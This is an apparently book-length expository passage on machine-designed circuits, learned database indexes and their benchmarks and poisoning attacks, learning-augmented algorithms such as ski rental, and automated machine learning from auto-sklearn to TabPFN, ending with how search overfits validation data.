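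*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) describes a later experiment that again varied the conditions but added an optional 6 MHz clock signal. The evolved circuit used the clock, and this time a digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly, although nothing in the set-up had required ordinary digital logic. The circuit probably came to use the clock because it was the only dependable source of timing as the temperature and the chip changed. If so, varying the conditions pushed the search towards the same solution that engineers had chosen, for much the same reason. The design was still unconventional, since the simulation showed many brief signals that most designers would have avoided.

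Varied testing also has limits. Gordon and Bentley describe work by Adrian Stoica and colleagues, who evolved circuits further at extreme temperatures until they worked there, and found that many then performed worse under normal conditions. They also describe attempts to evolve small circuits that multiply two numbers by testing them on only some of the possible input combinations. These attempts failed to produce circuits that were correct for the remaining combinations, even when the search used a new set of tests in every generation. Multiplying two three-bit numbers involves only 64 input combinations, so it is easy to test them all and be certain that a circuit is correct, but testing every combination for a circuit with hundreds of inputs would take longer than the age of the universe.

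### Radio circuits designed with deep learning

A group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University more recently used search to design radio-frequency circuits, which handle wireless signals. Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues described the method in *Nature Communications* in 2024. When signals oscillate tens of billions of times per second, the shape of a piece of metal on a chip strongly affects how they pass through it. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. The Princeton method instead divides the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 16 × 16 grid allows about 10⁷⁷ shapes.

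Calculating how one shape behaves requires solving the equations of electromagnetism, which is too slow to do for every candidate. The group therefore trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict a shape's behavior, and a search using those predictions can produce a design in minutes. Many of the designs look random. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them, but that they can work better than conventional ones.

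The group checked its designs by running the full electromagnetic simulation on the shapes the search had chosen, which would expose a wrong prediction by the network. It also had chips made, including amplifiers, and measured them. Measuring real chips matters because a simulator can leave out something important. Gordon and Bentley note that many circuits John Koza's group evolved in a simulator were impractical to build, because they relied on extremely high currents that the simulator allowed.

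Measurement can establish much more about the metal shapes than it could about Thompson's circuit, because the shapes respond linearly. If engineers know how a shape responds to each frequency, they can calculate its response to any mixture of them. Measurements across the working band therefore cover nearly every signal the shape will carry, even if nobody can explain why it has that form. Amplifiers are harder to check because they distort strong signals, so engineers also have to measure them at different power levels.

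## Looking up a record with a textbook index and with a learned one

Finding a record in a large sorted table is an ordinary database task that engineers can solve with either a written program or a fitted model. Each record has a key, such as a customer number or a timestamp. Given a key, the program or model must return the record's position in the table, or report that the table does not contain it. That is a short specification, and nobody could write a comparable one for playing checkers well. To avoid reading the whole table, a database keeps an index, a separate structure that narrows down where to look.

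### The B-tree and its guarantee

Binary search can find one key among 100 million without an index in at most 27 comparisons, but most of these read a distant part of the memory or disk, which takes much longer than the comparison itself. The B-tree, which Rudolf Bayer and Edward McCreight invented in 1970, needs fewer distant reads because it groups keys into pages. If every page holds 100 entries, the top page divides the table into 100 ranges and points to a page for each, and those pages divide the ranges again. The first page narrows the search from 100 million records to 1 million, the second to 10,000 and the third to 100, and the fourth finds the record.

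When a new record belongs on a full page, the program splits that page into two half-full ones and adds an entry to the page above, which may also split. If the top page splits, the tree gains a level. When deletions leave pages too empty, the program merges them. These rules keep every record the same number of pages from the top, and every page except the top one at least half full.

A tree with six levels has at least 2 entries in its top page and at least 50 in every other page, so it holds at least 2 × 50⁵ = 625 million records. A tree with 100 million records therefore has at most five levels, and a lookup reads at most five pages. A similar calculation gives at most six for 10 billion records. These limits are worst-case guarantees that hold for any keys in any order of arrival.

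### Predicting the position instead

In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a B-tree already behaves like a model, because it takes a key and estimates its position to within a page. Any other model could replace it if the size of that model's errors were known. For example, if the keys are all the whole numbers from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000, subtracting 1,000,000 from a key gives its exact position, and a tree would waste space. Real keys are less regular, but their positions often follow a fairly smooth curve that a model can fit.

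Take a table of ten keys, and the line position = 0.4 × key − 0.5.

| Key | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Prediction | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.1 |

The prediction is never off by more than 0.5, and the index stores this maximum error along with the line. To look up 20, the program computes 7.5, so the key can only be at position 7 or 8. It finds 19 at position 7 and 20 at position 8. To look up 14, it computes 5.1, which leaves only position 5. That position holds 13, so 14 is not in the table.

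This use of a model avoids the main difficulty with held-out tests. The index only has to work for the keys in this table, and the program can run the model on every one of them and record the worst error. Overfitting does no harm here, because a model that memorised all ten positions would be ideal. (Searches for a range, such as all keys from 14 to 20, need a little more care, since 14 itself is missing. Kraska and colleagues widen the search if the answer turns up at the edge of the expected region.)

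If the key 100 is now appended at position 10, the line predicts position 39.5 for it. With the old bound of 0.5, the program would look past the end of the table and wrongly report that the key was missing, so it has to recompute the bound, which becomes 29.5. The line predicts 6.3 for the key 17, so a lookup of 17 must then consider every position within 29.5 of 6.3, which is the whole table. Storing the worst overestimate (29.5) and the worst underestimate (0.5) separately, as Kraska and colleagues do, narrows this to positions 0 to 6. Refitting the line by least squares gives errors of up to 3.7 positions, so a lookup may have to consider eight positions instead of one or two.

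All of these versions return the right answer as long as the bound is up to date. Their speed is much harder to predict, because one unusual key made lookups of the other ten slower. In a B-tree, the same key would have added one entry to one page and perhaps caused that page to split.

### Stacking the models

Kraska and colleagues first trained a small neural network on the timestamps of 200 million web server requests. Each prediction took about 80,000 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), compared with about 300 for a B-tree and 900 for plain binary search. Most of the delay came from software designed for much larger networks, but accuracy was also a problem. A single model can easily narrow 100 million positions down to about 10,000, but narrowing those to 100 is difficult because the curve is irregular at small scales, even though it looks smooth overall.

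They solved this by stacking models in a recursive model index. The first model makes a rough prediction of the record's position, which selects one of thousands of second-stage models, usually simple lines, to make the final prediction. With 200 million records and 10,000 second-stage models, a rough prediction of position 61,234,567 selects model number 10,000 × 61,234,567 ÷ 200,000,000, which rounds down to 3,061. Each line covers only 20,000 records on average. The index stores each line's worst errors separately, so an outlier like the key 100 only slows down lookups that use the same line.

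They also described a hybrid that replaces any second-stage model with a B-tree if the model's worst error exceeds a set threshold. If the data are hard enough to learn, almost the entire index becomes a B-tree, so its worst-case performance is roughly that of a B-tree.

### How fast learned indexes are

In the original experiments, a learned index of 1.5 megabytes found a key among about 200 million map longitudes in 82 nanoseconds. The fastest B-tree took 265 nanoseconds and used 13 megabytes. On web server timestamps, where traffic varies with term dates, lunch breaks and holidays, the best learned index took 126 nanoseconds and the best B-tree took 260. The advantage nearly disappeared for text keys, where the best learned index took 1,155 nanoseconds and the best B-tree took 1,247. Several other learned versions were slower than that B-tree. None of these tests involved adding new keys.

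Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020) compared well-tuned versions of both kinds in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*. Kraska was a co-author, so the benchmark was not fully independent. On book-popularity data from Amazon, the stacked index took 181 nanoseconds and used 48 megabytes, compared with 482 nanoseconds and 166 megabytes for a B-tree. At almost every size, neither kind beat a simple lookup table on OpenStreetMap location codes. These codes flatten a two-dimensional map into a single sequence that is erratic even over short stretches.

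The same benchmark contained a real case like the appended key 100. In a set of 200 million Facebook user IDs, about 100 were vastly larger than the rest. They ruined the performance of the simple lookup table, which divides the range of possible keys into equal parts, while the learned indexes still did well. A program written by a person can therefore also be sensitive to unusual data if it depends on the keys being evenly spread.

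The error bound was not enough to predict the speed. With search regions of the same average size, one learned index took 250 nanoseconds and another took 480. Marcus and colleagues could explain 95% of the variation in speed using three hardware counts, but getting those counts requires running the index. The most important count was how often the processor had to wait for main memory.

### What happens when the table grows

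In the most thorough independent test so far, *Synchronized Rebuilds* (October 2026), Namuganga and Bindschaedler ran 13 indexes, nine of them learned, more than 4,000 times. They treat the advantage of learned indexes as well established when programs mostly read the data. That advantage shrinks as the table grows. On one dataset of 50 million keys, a learned index named ALEX handled 3.5 million operations a second, while a B+-tree (a common variant that keeps all records on the bottom level) handled 1.1 million. At 200 million keys, ALEX was a quarter slower, and two other learned indexes had lost 42% and 50% of their speed.

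The table below shows one of their tests, in which 16 threads (parallel streams of work) added 300 million keys to an initial 100 million. The lookup times come from a separate run in which 90% of operations were lookups.

| Index | Time to add the keys | Inserts slower than 100 microseconds | Typical lookup | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEX, version for many threads | 17.2 s | 70,928 | 456 ns | 18.0 GB |
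| The same, with Namuganga and Bindschaedler's changes | 17.3 s | 4,029 | 456 ns | 18.6 GB |
| FINEdex (learned) | 33.8 s | 5,753 | 873 ns | 40.3 GB |
| B+-tree | 25.5 s | 6,943 | 918 ns | 15.4 GB |

ALEX leaves gaps in its arrays for new keys. The initial load fills every array to 70%, and when an array reaches 80%, the program rebuilds it at 60%. Because the arrays start equally full, they fill up together if new keys arrive evenly. The first wave of rebuilds should come when the table has grown by a factor of 0.8/0.7, and each later wave after a further factor of 0.8/0.6. For a table that starts with 100 million keys, the waves should come at about 114, 152, 203, 271 and 361 million keys.

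When Namuganga and Bindschaedler ran this test on one thread, 89% of the slow inserts fell in the five of 24 batches that contained these points. They then changed two of the three percentages and predicted which batches the waves would move to. In all eight runs, the three largest waves fell in exactly those batches. B-trees have similar waves, but a page split in this test copied 31 entries, whereas an ALEX rebuild could copy up to 32,768 and block other operations on that array. The changes in the second row of the table move most of this work to background threads and let other operations continue meanwhile.

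So the longest delays in a learned index were predictable from three numbers that a programmer had typed into the source code. They were much less predictable on the OpenStreetMap codes, where the keys are so unevenly distributed that the arrays fill at different rates. Only 40% of slow inserts fell in the predicted batches, compared with the 21% expected if slow inserts were spread evenly.

The study also tested correctness by reading back every key. Three of the five learned indexes built for many threads lost keys or stopped making progress, while the B+-tree lost no keys. In a stress test, the released version of ALEX lost 19% to 92% of a sample of keys in three of eight runs and crashed in another. The main cause was a bug in the code that enlarges the top of the tree. Another bug, closer to the learned part, was a rounding problem that could make the program store a key on one side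 of a boundary and later look for it on the other. FINEdex lost one or two keys in two of nine runs, and XIndex stalled in four of nine, but both ran with a substitute for a proprietary mathematical routine, which may have contributed.

The benchmark suite from *Are Updatable Learned Indexes Ready?* (2022) would have missed the losses, because it counts the success messages each index returns. The argument that a learned index always gives the right answer is about the design, so it holds for a program only if the program implements the design correctly, as was true of the proof of binary search.

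Commercial use of learned indexes is still limited. Vashisth, Michaud and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB* that production systems do not yet use them, though the search engine Manticore Search and the database Infinity both do. They investigated one obstacle in RocksDB, a storage system that collects new records in a small table in memory and then writes them to disk. With a gigabyte of memory, ALEX could accept records about three times as fast as the usual structure. With a realistic 64 megabytes, the table filled up and started again roughly every 0.4 seconds, well before ALEX had adapted to the data, and the advantage disappeared. They solved this by keeping the structure of the old index when starting a new one. Their system was up to 1.5 times faster at writing and 2.1 times faster at reading than earlier learned-index systems of this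 type.

Results for geographical data also vary. *Evaluating Learned Spatial Indexes* (2026) reports that speed can depend heavily on the data, the queries and the storage medium, and offers a decision tree to help engineers choose an index.

### Poisoned data

If the speed of an index depends on its data, someone who can add records may be able to slow it down deliberately. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) was the first study of such poisoning attacks. Adding a key moves every later key along by one position. In the ten-key table, adding 14, 15 and 16 moves 17 from position 6 to position 9, and the smallest possible worst error for a straight-line fit rises from 0.375 to about 0.86. None of the new keys looks unusual, so a filter for outliers would not catch them.

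Kornaropoulos and colleagues increased the squared error of a stacked index by a factor of up to 300, and that of individual second-stage models by a factor of up to 3,000. A 300-fold increase in squared error corresponds to predictions that are about 17 times further off, which adds only about four steps to a binary search. The study did not measure lookup times. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) notes that a later test of several learned indexes, by Bachfischer and colleagues, found limited sensitivity to some attacks, though mostly on small, synthetic datasets.

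### Learned indexes with a worst-case bound

One response is to fix the maximum error in advance and let the size of the model vary. In *The PGM-index*, Ferragina and Vinciguerra (2020) choose a maximum error ε (epsilon) and cover the keys with as few straight segments as possible, none of which is off by more than ε. With ε = 1, the first ten keys need one segment and the added key, 100, needs another. The outlier uses a little more memory and leaves the other lookups almost unaffected.

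The number of segments is limited even for the worst possible data. A horizontal line through the middle of the positions of any 2ε consecutive keys is off by at most ε, so every segment can cover at least 2ε keys, except the last, which may run out of keys. With ε = 128, a table of 200 million keys needs at most 781,250 segments. To find the right segment, the index treats the first keys of the segments as a new table and covers that in the same way, repeating until one segment remains. The number of segments falls to at most 3,052, then 12, then 1, so a lookup passes through at most four levels for any data, which is the same kind of guarantee a B-tree gives.

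The PGM-index is somewhat slower than the stacked index. Ferragina and Vinciguerra reported that it was faster, but Marcus and colleagues found it slower on all four of their datasets. They traced the discrepancy to missing optimisations in the version of the stacked index used in the earlier comparison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) tested how much the guarantee helps against an attacker who knows every key and can add 10% more before the index is built. On one real dataset, the number of segments rose from 663 to about 79,800, and the index became 120 times larger. On the other real datasets, it became 1.5 to 6.7 times larger. Lookups slowed by at most 22%. The B+-tree grew by 10%, as it would with any extra keys, and its speed hardly changed.

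Sato and colleagues conclude that a worst-case bound alone does not make an index robust, because people choose the PGM-index for usually doing far better than its bound, and an attack can remove much of that advantage. Even in the 120-fold case, though, the attacked index took only 1.2 megabytes, against 15.6 for the B+-tree, and the lookup times were almost equal. They also calculated, for each dataset, the most segments that any choice of added keys could produce. For the worst-affected dataset, this limit was 196 times the original number. An administrator can therefore get a much tighter guarantee for a particular table than the general one.

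### Algorithms with predictions

A learned index combines a prediction that may be wrong with a written search procedure that limits how much a wrong prediction slows the lookup. The final search does not need an error bound. It can start at the predicted position and move outwards in steps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it has passed the key, then use binary search on the last stretch. In a table of 200 million keys, this takes about 13 comparisons if the prediction is 100 positions off. If the prediction is useless, it takes about 55, roughly twice as many as binary search without a prediction.

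Researchers study this kind of arrangement in general under the name "algorithms with predictions". *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 paper) measures an algorithm by its competitive ratio, which is its cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. An algorithm's consistency is its worst ratio when the prediction is perfect, and its robustness is its worst ratio across all predictions.

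The main example is a skier who does not know how long a trip will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs b. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and then buy. If skis cost 10, the skier pays at most 19 when 10 would have been enough, and for any b the skier pays less than twice the lowest possible cost. Relying completely on a forecast is ideal if it is right, but a skier who wrongly expects a short trip and keeps renting could pay any amount.

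Kumar and colleagues use a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 to set how far to trust the forecast, with lower values meaning more trust. If the forecast is for b days or more, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ, rounding up in both cases. They prove that this rule has

consistency 1 + λ and robustness 1 + 1/λ.

With λ = ½, the skier pays at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right and at most 3 times if it is wrong. This is what happens when skis cost 10:

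| Forecast | Day of purchase | Worst result if the forecast is right | Worst result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days or more | 5 | Pays 14 instead of 10 (ratio 1.4) | Trip ends on day 5: pays 14 instead of 5 (ratio 2.8) |
| Fewer than 10 days | 20 | Only rents, which is the best choice (ratio 1) | Trip lasts 20 days or more: pays 29 instead of 10 (ratio 2.9) |

The proof of the robustness limit follows the last column. The worst case is a trip that ends just after the skier buys skis. After a long forecast, the skier has paid at most about λb + b when λb would have been enough. After a short forecast, the skier has paid at most b/λ + b when b would have been enough. In both cases, the ratio of the two amounts is 1 + 1/λ.

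The cost also rises gradually as the forecast gets worse. If the forecast is off by η (eta) days and the lowest possible cost is OPT, the ratio is at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) × OPT) and never exceeds 1 + 1/λ. For λ = ½ and a lowest cost of 10, a forecast that is one day off raises the limit from 1.5 to 1.7.

A skier who ignores forecasts never pays more than twice the minimum, but this one might pay nearly three times the minimum. According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), Wei and Zhang proved in 2020 that no rule of this kind can improve one of the two numbers without making the other worse.

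That result concerns the worst forecast the skier could receive, and a rule can still do better for particular forecasts. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) gives a rule under which the skier buys on day b whenever the forecast is short. With skis at 10, the skier buys on day 10 instead of day 20. A correct short forecast still leads to the lowest possible cost, and the worst ratio after a wrong one falls from 2.9 to 1.9. If the forecast is for 12 days, the skier rents for all 12 and buys on day 13 if the trip continues. The ratio is then 1.2 if the forecast is right and at most 2.2 if it is wrong. For forecasts of 15 days or more, the skier still buys on day 5, and the ratio is still at most 1.5 if the forecast is right and 3 if it is wrong.

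## Auto-sklearn and the automatic choice of models

The designers of learned indexes chose by hand which kind of model to fit and how many to stack. Decisions like these take up much of a data scientist's time. Auto-sklearn, a free program that researchers at the University of Freiburg introduced in 2015, makes these choices automatically for data in tables.

Suppose a bank has a table of past customers, with a column recording who left, and wants to predict which current customers will leave. A data scientist has to decide how to fill in missing ages (with the average or the median, for example), how to turn a text column such as "region" into numbers, whether to rescale the columns so that large numbers like incomes don't outweigh small ones like ages, and whether to drop or merge some columns.

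The next choice is the learning algorithm. A decision tree sorts customers by a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. A support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary between the two groups. Every algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings that someone must fix before fitting starts, such as the number of trees in a random forest.

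The best algorithm varies from dataset to dataset. In *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, Feurer, Klein and colleagues tuned each of 15 algorithms for 24 hours on each of 13 datasets. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, an SVM had an error rate of 1.5% and gradient boosting 3.9%. On another dataset, gradient boosting had an error rate of 1.8% and the same kind of SVM 17.9%. Auto-sklearn, which could choose among all 15 algorithms and had 48 hours, came close to the better of the two on both datasets, with error rates of 1.6% and 2.2%.

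### One search problem

Picking an algorithm first and tuning it afterwards can go wrong, because an algorithm that looks poor may only be badly tuned. An earlier system, Auto-WEKA, therefore treated both choices as a single problem, called combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation (CASH). Auto-sklearn adopted this formulation.

CASH asks for the algorithm and settings with the lowest average error in cross-validation. In K-fold cross-validation, the program divides the data into K parts, called folds. It fits the model K times, leaving out a different fold each time, and measures the error on the fold it left out. In symbols, the problem is to find

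(A\*, λ\*) = argmin over j and λ ∈ Λⱼ of (1/K) × Σᵢ L(Aⱼ, λ, trainᵢ, validᵢ)

Here Aⱼ is one of the algorithms, Λⱼ is the set of settings it allows, and λ is one choice from that set. L is the error on fold i (validᵢ) after fitting to the rest of the data (trainᵢ). "Argmin" means the algorithm and settings that make the average error smallest. If K is 3 and a candidate's errors on the three folds are 9%, 11% and 13%, its score is 11%.

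Auto-sklearn searches over 15 classifiers (algorithms that sort examples into categories), 14 methods of preprocessing the columns and 4 of preprocessing the values in them, with 110 hyperparameters in total. Most hyperparameters matter only when the search picks the component they belong to. The search space is still large, because there are about 200 pairings of a classifier with a column method, and many hyperparameters can take any value in a range.

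People still wrote this menu, just as Samuel wrote the list of features for his checkers program. When Feurer and colleagues compared a basic version of auto-sklearn with Auto-WEKA on 21 datasets, auto-sklearn won on 6, tied on 12 and lost on 3. On those three, Auto-WEKA had usually chosen a kind of pruned decision tree that auto-sklearn couldn't choose because its software library didn't contain it.

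### Starting from earlier datasets

A search that starts without prior results wastes its first trials on poor candidates. Auto-sklearn avoids this through meta-learning, which uses results from earlier datasets to guide the search on a new one.

The Freiburg group ran a 24-hour search on each of 140 public datasets and stored the best pipeline (the whole chain from preprocessing to classifier) for each. They also described each dataset by 38 numbers, such as its size, its number of categories and how skewed its columns were. For a new dataset, auto-sklearn computes the same 38 numbers and adds up their differences from those of each stored dataset. It then tries the stored pipelines of the 25 closest datasets before searching further.

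To test the warm start fairly, the group left out each dataset's own record when searching on that dataset. The warm start helped a great deal from the first pipeline. Its advantage shrank over each hour-long search, because the plain search eventually found good pipelines on some datasets too.

### Bayesian optimisation

After the warm start, auto-sklearn chooses each new trial by Bayesian optimisation. Training a pipeline takes seconds or minutes, so the program first fits a surrogate model that quickly predicts a pipeline's error from its settings. It then uses an acquisition rule to choose the pipeline most worth training and testing. It updates the surrogate with the result and repeats the cycle.

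Auto-sklearn's surrogate is a random forest. Each tree in it makes its own prediction, so the spread of the predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. A common acquisition rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best error so far, counting zero whenever it would not:

expected improvement = average of max(0, best error so far − predicted error)

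This example uses invented numbers and a forest of only four trees. The best result so far is 11%, from gradient boosting with a learning rate of 0.1. (The learning rate sets how large a correction each new tree makes.)

| Round | Candidate | Predicted errors (%) | Average | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boosting, rate 0.09 | 10.8, 10.9, 11.1, 11.2 | 11.0 | 0.075 |
| 1 | Boosting, rate 0.03 | 9.5, 10.5, 12.5, 13.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
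| 1 | SVM | 13, 14, 14, 15 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Boosting, rate 0.09 | 10.4, 10.6, 10.8, 11.0 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 2 | Boosting, rate 0.01 | 9.2, 9.8, 10.6, 11.2 | 10.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | SVM | 13, 14, 14, 15 | 14.0 | 0 |

In round 1, the rule picks the rate of 0.03. The trees' average prediction for this rate is worse than the current best error of 11%, but two of the four trees predict improvements of 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points. The other two count as zero, so the expected improvement is (1.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5 points. If the real trial gives an error of 10%, that becomes the error to beat, and the program refits the forest with the new result.

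In round 2, a rate of 0.09 no longer offers any expected improvement, so the rule tries an even lower rate, 0.01. Suppose this one gives 10.3%. The best result doesn't change, but later forests will now predict that very low rates don't help. (SMAC, the optimiser inside auto-sklearn, computes the average from a bell curve fitted to the trees' predictions instead of from the trees directly. It also saves time by testing one fold at a time and abandoning candidates that start badly.)

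Nobody can predict which pipeline this process will return. It stops when its time runs out, so a faster computer completes more trials and may return a different pipeline, even with the same data and random numbers.

### Keeping the runners-up

By the end of the search, Auto-sklearn has trained many models, and some are nearly as good as the best one. It combines them into an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions it averages.

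Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models give these probabilities to the correct answer on three validation examples, where anything below 0.5 counts as a mistake:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average of A and B | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Average of A and C | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

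Each model makes one mistake. A and B together still get example 3 wrong, but A and C together get every example right. Auto-sklearn starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model improves the validation score most, until it has made 50 picks. It can pick the same model more than once, and a model picked 10 times has a weight of 0.2. Feurer and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways to set the weights, but those overfitted the validation data.

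### Successive halving and a fixed portfolio

*Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version whose search can also use successive halving. This method trains many candidates briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the training for the rest, and repeats. With 16 pipelines, the rounds might be 16 pipelines for 1 minute each, 8 for 2 minutes, 4 for 4, 2 for 8 and 1 for 16. Each round takes 16 minutes, so the total is 80 minutes, while training all 16 for the full time would take 256 minutes. The early rounds may drop a pipeline that improves slowly but would have won, such as boosting with a low learning rate.

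The new version also dropped the 38 numbers. Computing them took so long that auto-sklearn had exceeded the time limit and failed on one track of a competition, and many of them were undefined for tables with missing values. The new version instead starts every dataset with the same portfolio, a fixed list of pipelines to try first. The developers built this list greedily, each time adding the pipeline that most reduced the error across their collection of datasets, given the ones already on the list.

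The greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement that the best portfolio of the same size would give, with scores scaled so that an empty portfolio gets the worst possible result. But the guarantee covers only the datasets used to build the portfolio, which don't include the bank's table. In tests on 39 other datasets, the new version did substantially better in 10 minutes than the original did in an hour.

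### The ChaLearn challenges

ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine learning competitions, held contests in which such systems had to work under strict limits on time and memory. *Thank You, and Farewell* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2026), which gives the winners' own account, reports that auto-sklearn placed in the top three in nine of the ten phases of the first challenge (2015–2016) and won six. In the final two rounds it won both the automatic track and the track that allowed people to adjust their systems by hand. In the second challenge (2017–2018), a version with the portfolio and successive halving beat all 41 other systems.

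That account was also the founders' farewell to automl.org, the website that had represented their work since 2014, which they closed on 6 August 2026. They explained that the field had outgrown a laboratory's website, since it now has its own conference, textbooks and commercial products. Some of the groups behind the site, in Freiburg, Hannover and Tübingen, had also moved to other cities and others to broader subjects, so a shared front page would no longer be accurate. The software remains available.

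Hutter and colleagues call TabPFN the latest development in the same line of work. It removes the need for most of the search that auto-sklearn does.

### Less search, more preparation

The move away from search had begun earlier. AutoGluon, first developed at Amazon, fits many kinds of model, mostly with settings its developers chose in advance, and focuses more on combining them.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets with a public leaderboard, shows the value of combining models. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win on about 10 datasets for each one it loses, and a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. RealMLP, a neural network trained on each dataset, scored 1,238 with default settings, 1,342 after a search over 200 random configurations, and 1,564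 when an ensemble combined those configurations. CatBoost, a gradient boosting program, scored 1,427, 1,469 and 1,482 in the same three settings, so RealMLP beat it only when both used ensembles.

TabPFN is a neural network that its developers train on synthetic tables, so the heavy computation is done before a user supplies a table. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program generates such tables for a similar network. The program picks a number of rows and columns, draws a random diagram of which quantities depend on which, and assigns a random formula to each dependency. Some of the quantities become columns and one becomes the answer to predict. A very simple table might have random incomes, debts that depend on income plus noise, and a label that is "yes" when debt exceeds half of income. The program discards tables in which the other columns can't predict the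 answer.

During training by gradient descent, the network receives tables with some of the answers hidden and predicts them. Cheng and colleagues followed a schedule of 550,000 steps with 64 tables each, or about 35 million tables. To use the finished network, the bank enters the data for its past and current customers together, and the network predicts the answers for the current ones without changing its weights. The network has in effect learned a general procedure for fitting tables, and running it once, or a few times to average the results, replaces hours of trials.

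People's assumptions now enter through the table generator instead of the menu of algorithms. Cheng and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping an existing network design and changing only the generator. The Elo rating rose by 228 points on TabArena's 13 datasets with numerical answers, but by only 12 on the 38 with categories as answers. They caution that discarding unpredictable tables may make such a network perform worse on real data with weak patterns and a lot of noise.

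According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Hutter's co-founded company Prior Labs, the first version of TabPFN accepted up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the September 2026 version accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* reports that earlier in 2026 a four-hour run of AutoGluon still led the TabArena leaderboard. By May, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that a slower "thinking" version of its network was 220 points ahead of AutoGluon. In September, the standard TabPFN-3.5 led a newer AutoGluon by 130 points, which corresponds to winning on about 68% of datasets, and took a fifth of the time.

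This is part of the TabArena leaderboard in October 2026, as Cheng and colleagues recorded it:

| Place out of 99 | Method | Kind | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kumo-Tabular | Network trained in advance | 1,957 |
| 2 | LimiX-2 | Network trained in advance | 1,948 |
| 4 | TabPFN-3.5 | Network trained in advance | 1,859 |
| 21 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | Network fitted to each dataset | 1,476 |
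| 25 | LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | Gradient boosting | 1,411 |

The margins of error for the first two overlap heavily, so their order means little. The 481-point gap between first and 21st place is much more reliable, and corresponds to first place beating 21st on about 94% of datasets. Researchers use the term "tabular foundation models" for the networks they train in advance.

Auto-sklearn reports which algorithms and settings it chose, so a specialist can check whether they make sense for the problem. TabPFN-3.5 applies the same 220 million weights to every table, and a user who chooses it for its accuracy gives up any comparable record of how it handled a particular table.

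Language-model agents work more like a human data scientist than auto-sklearn does. The agent writes a program that cleans the table and fits a model, runs it, reads the validation score and edits the program. It can try any program the language model can write, so it can invent a useful new column, which no setting in auto-sklearn would do. It can also make mistakes that a fixed set of options prevents, such as copying information from the validation examples into the training data. Agents such as AIDE² now improve machine-learning agents in turn.

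Deciding which data suit a task has been harder to automate. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tried using agents to select and prepare benchmark datasets. The agents had limited success, and people ended up verifying every result.

### How a search weakens its own evidence

Every candidate that a search scores on the same validation examples makes the winner's score less trustworthy. Hoeffding's margin on 10,000 examples is 1.4 percentage points for one model chosen in advance but 2.3 for the best of 1,000. If the search tries M models, the probability that at least one of their scores is off by t or more can be up to M times as large:

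2M × exp(−2nt²)

The margin, which is the value of t that makes this 0.05, grows slowly with the number of candidates. Even a million candidates would raise it only to about 3.0 points. It grows much faster as the number of examples falls. With 1,000 candidates and 500 examples, it is about 10 points, which is too wide to be much use.

The error also has a direction, because a search picks the candidate that looks best, and luck is one way to look good. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true error rate of exactly 10% and make their mistakes independently. On 10,000 examples, the luckiest will typically score about 9%. On 500 examples, it will score about 6%, although it is no better than the other 999. Real candidates resemble each other and share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. (They can also score almost the same while disagreeing about individual customers.)

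Erickson and colleagues measured this overfitting to the validation set directly by keeping separate test data that the searches never used. ModernNCA, a neural network that compares each new example with similar past ones, ranked first among the models on validation data and sixth on test data. Its test results were best after 25 configurations and then got worse, while its validation score kept improving. Combining 10 of its configurations in an ensemble led to more overfitting than using 201 configurations of any method that wasn't a neural network.

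The problem also affected ensembles of different kinds of model. Because the program chose members by validation score, it gave the largest weights to ModernNCA and RealMLP, which had overfitted most, and too little weight to TabM, a neural network that had hardly overfitted. The combined ensemble still beat each individual method and AutoGluon on the test data. A search can therefore find a very good solution but produce a misleading estimate of how good it is.

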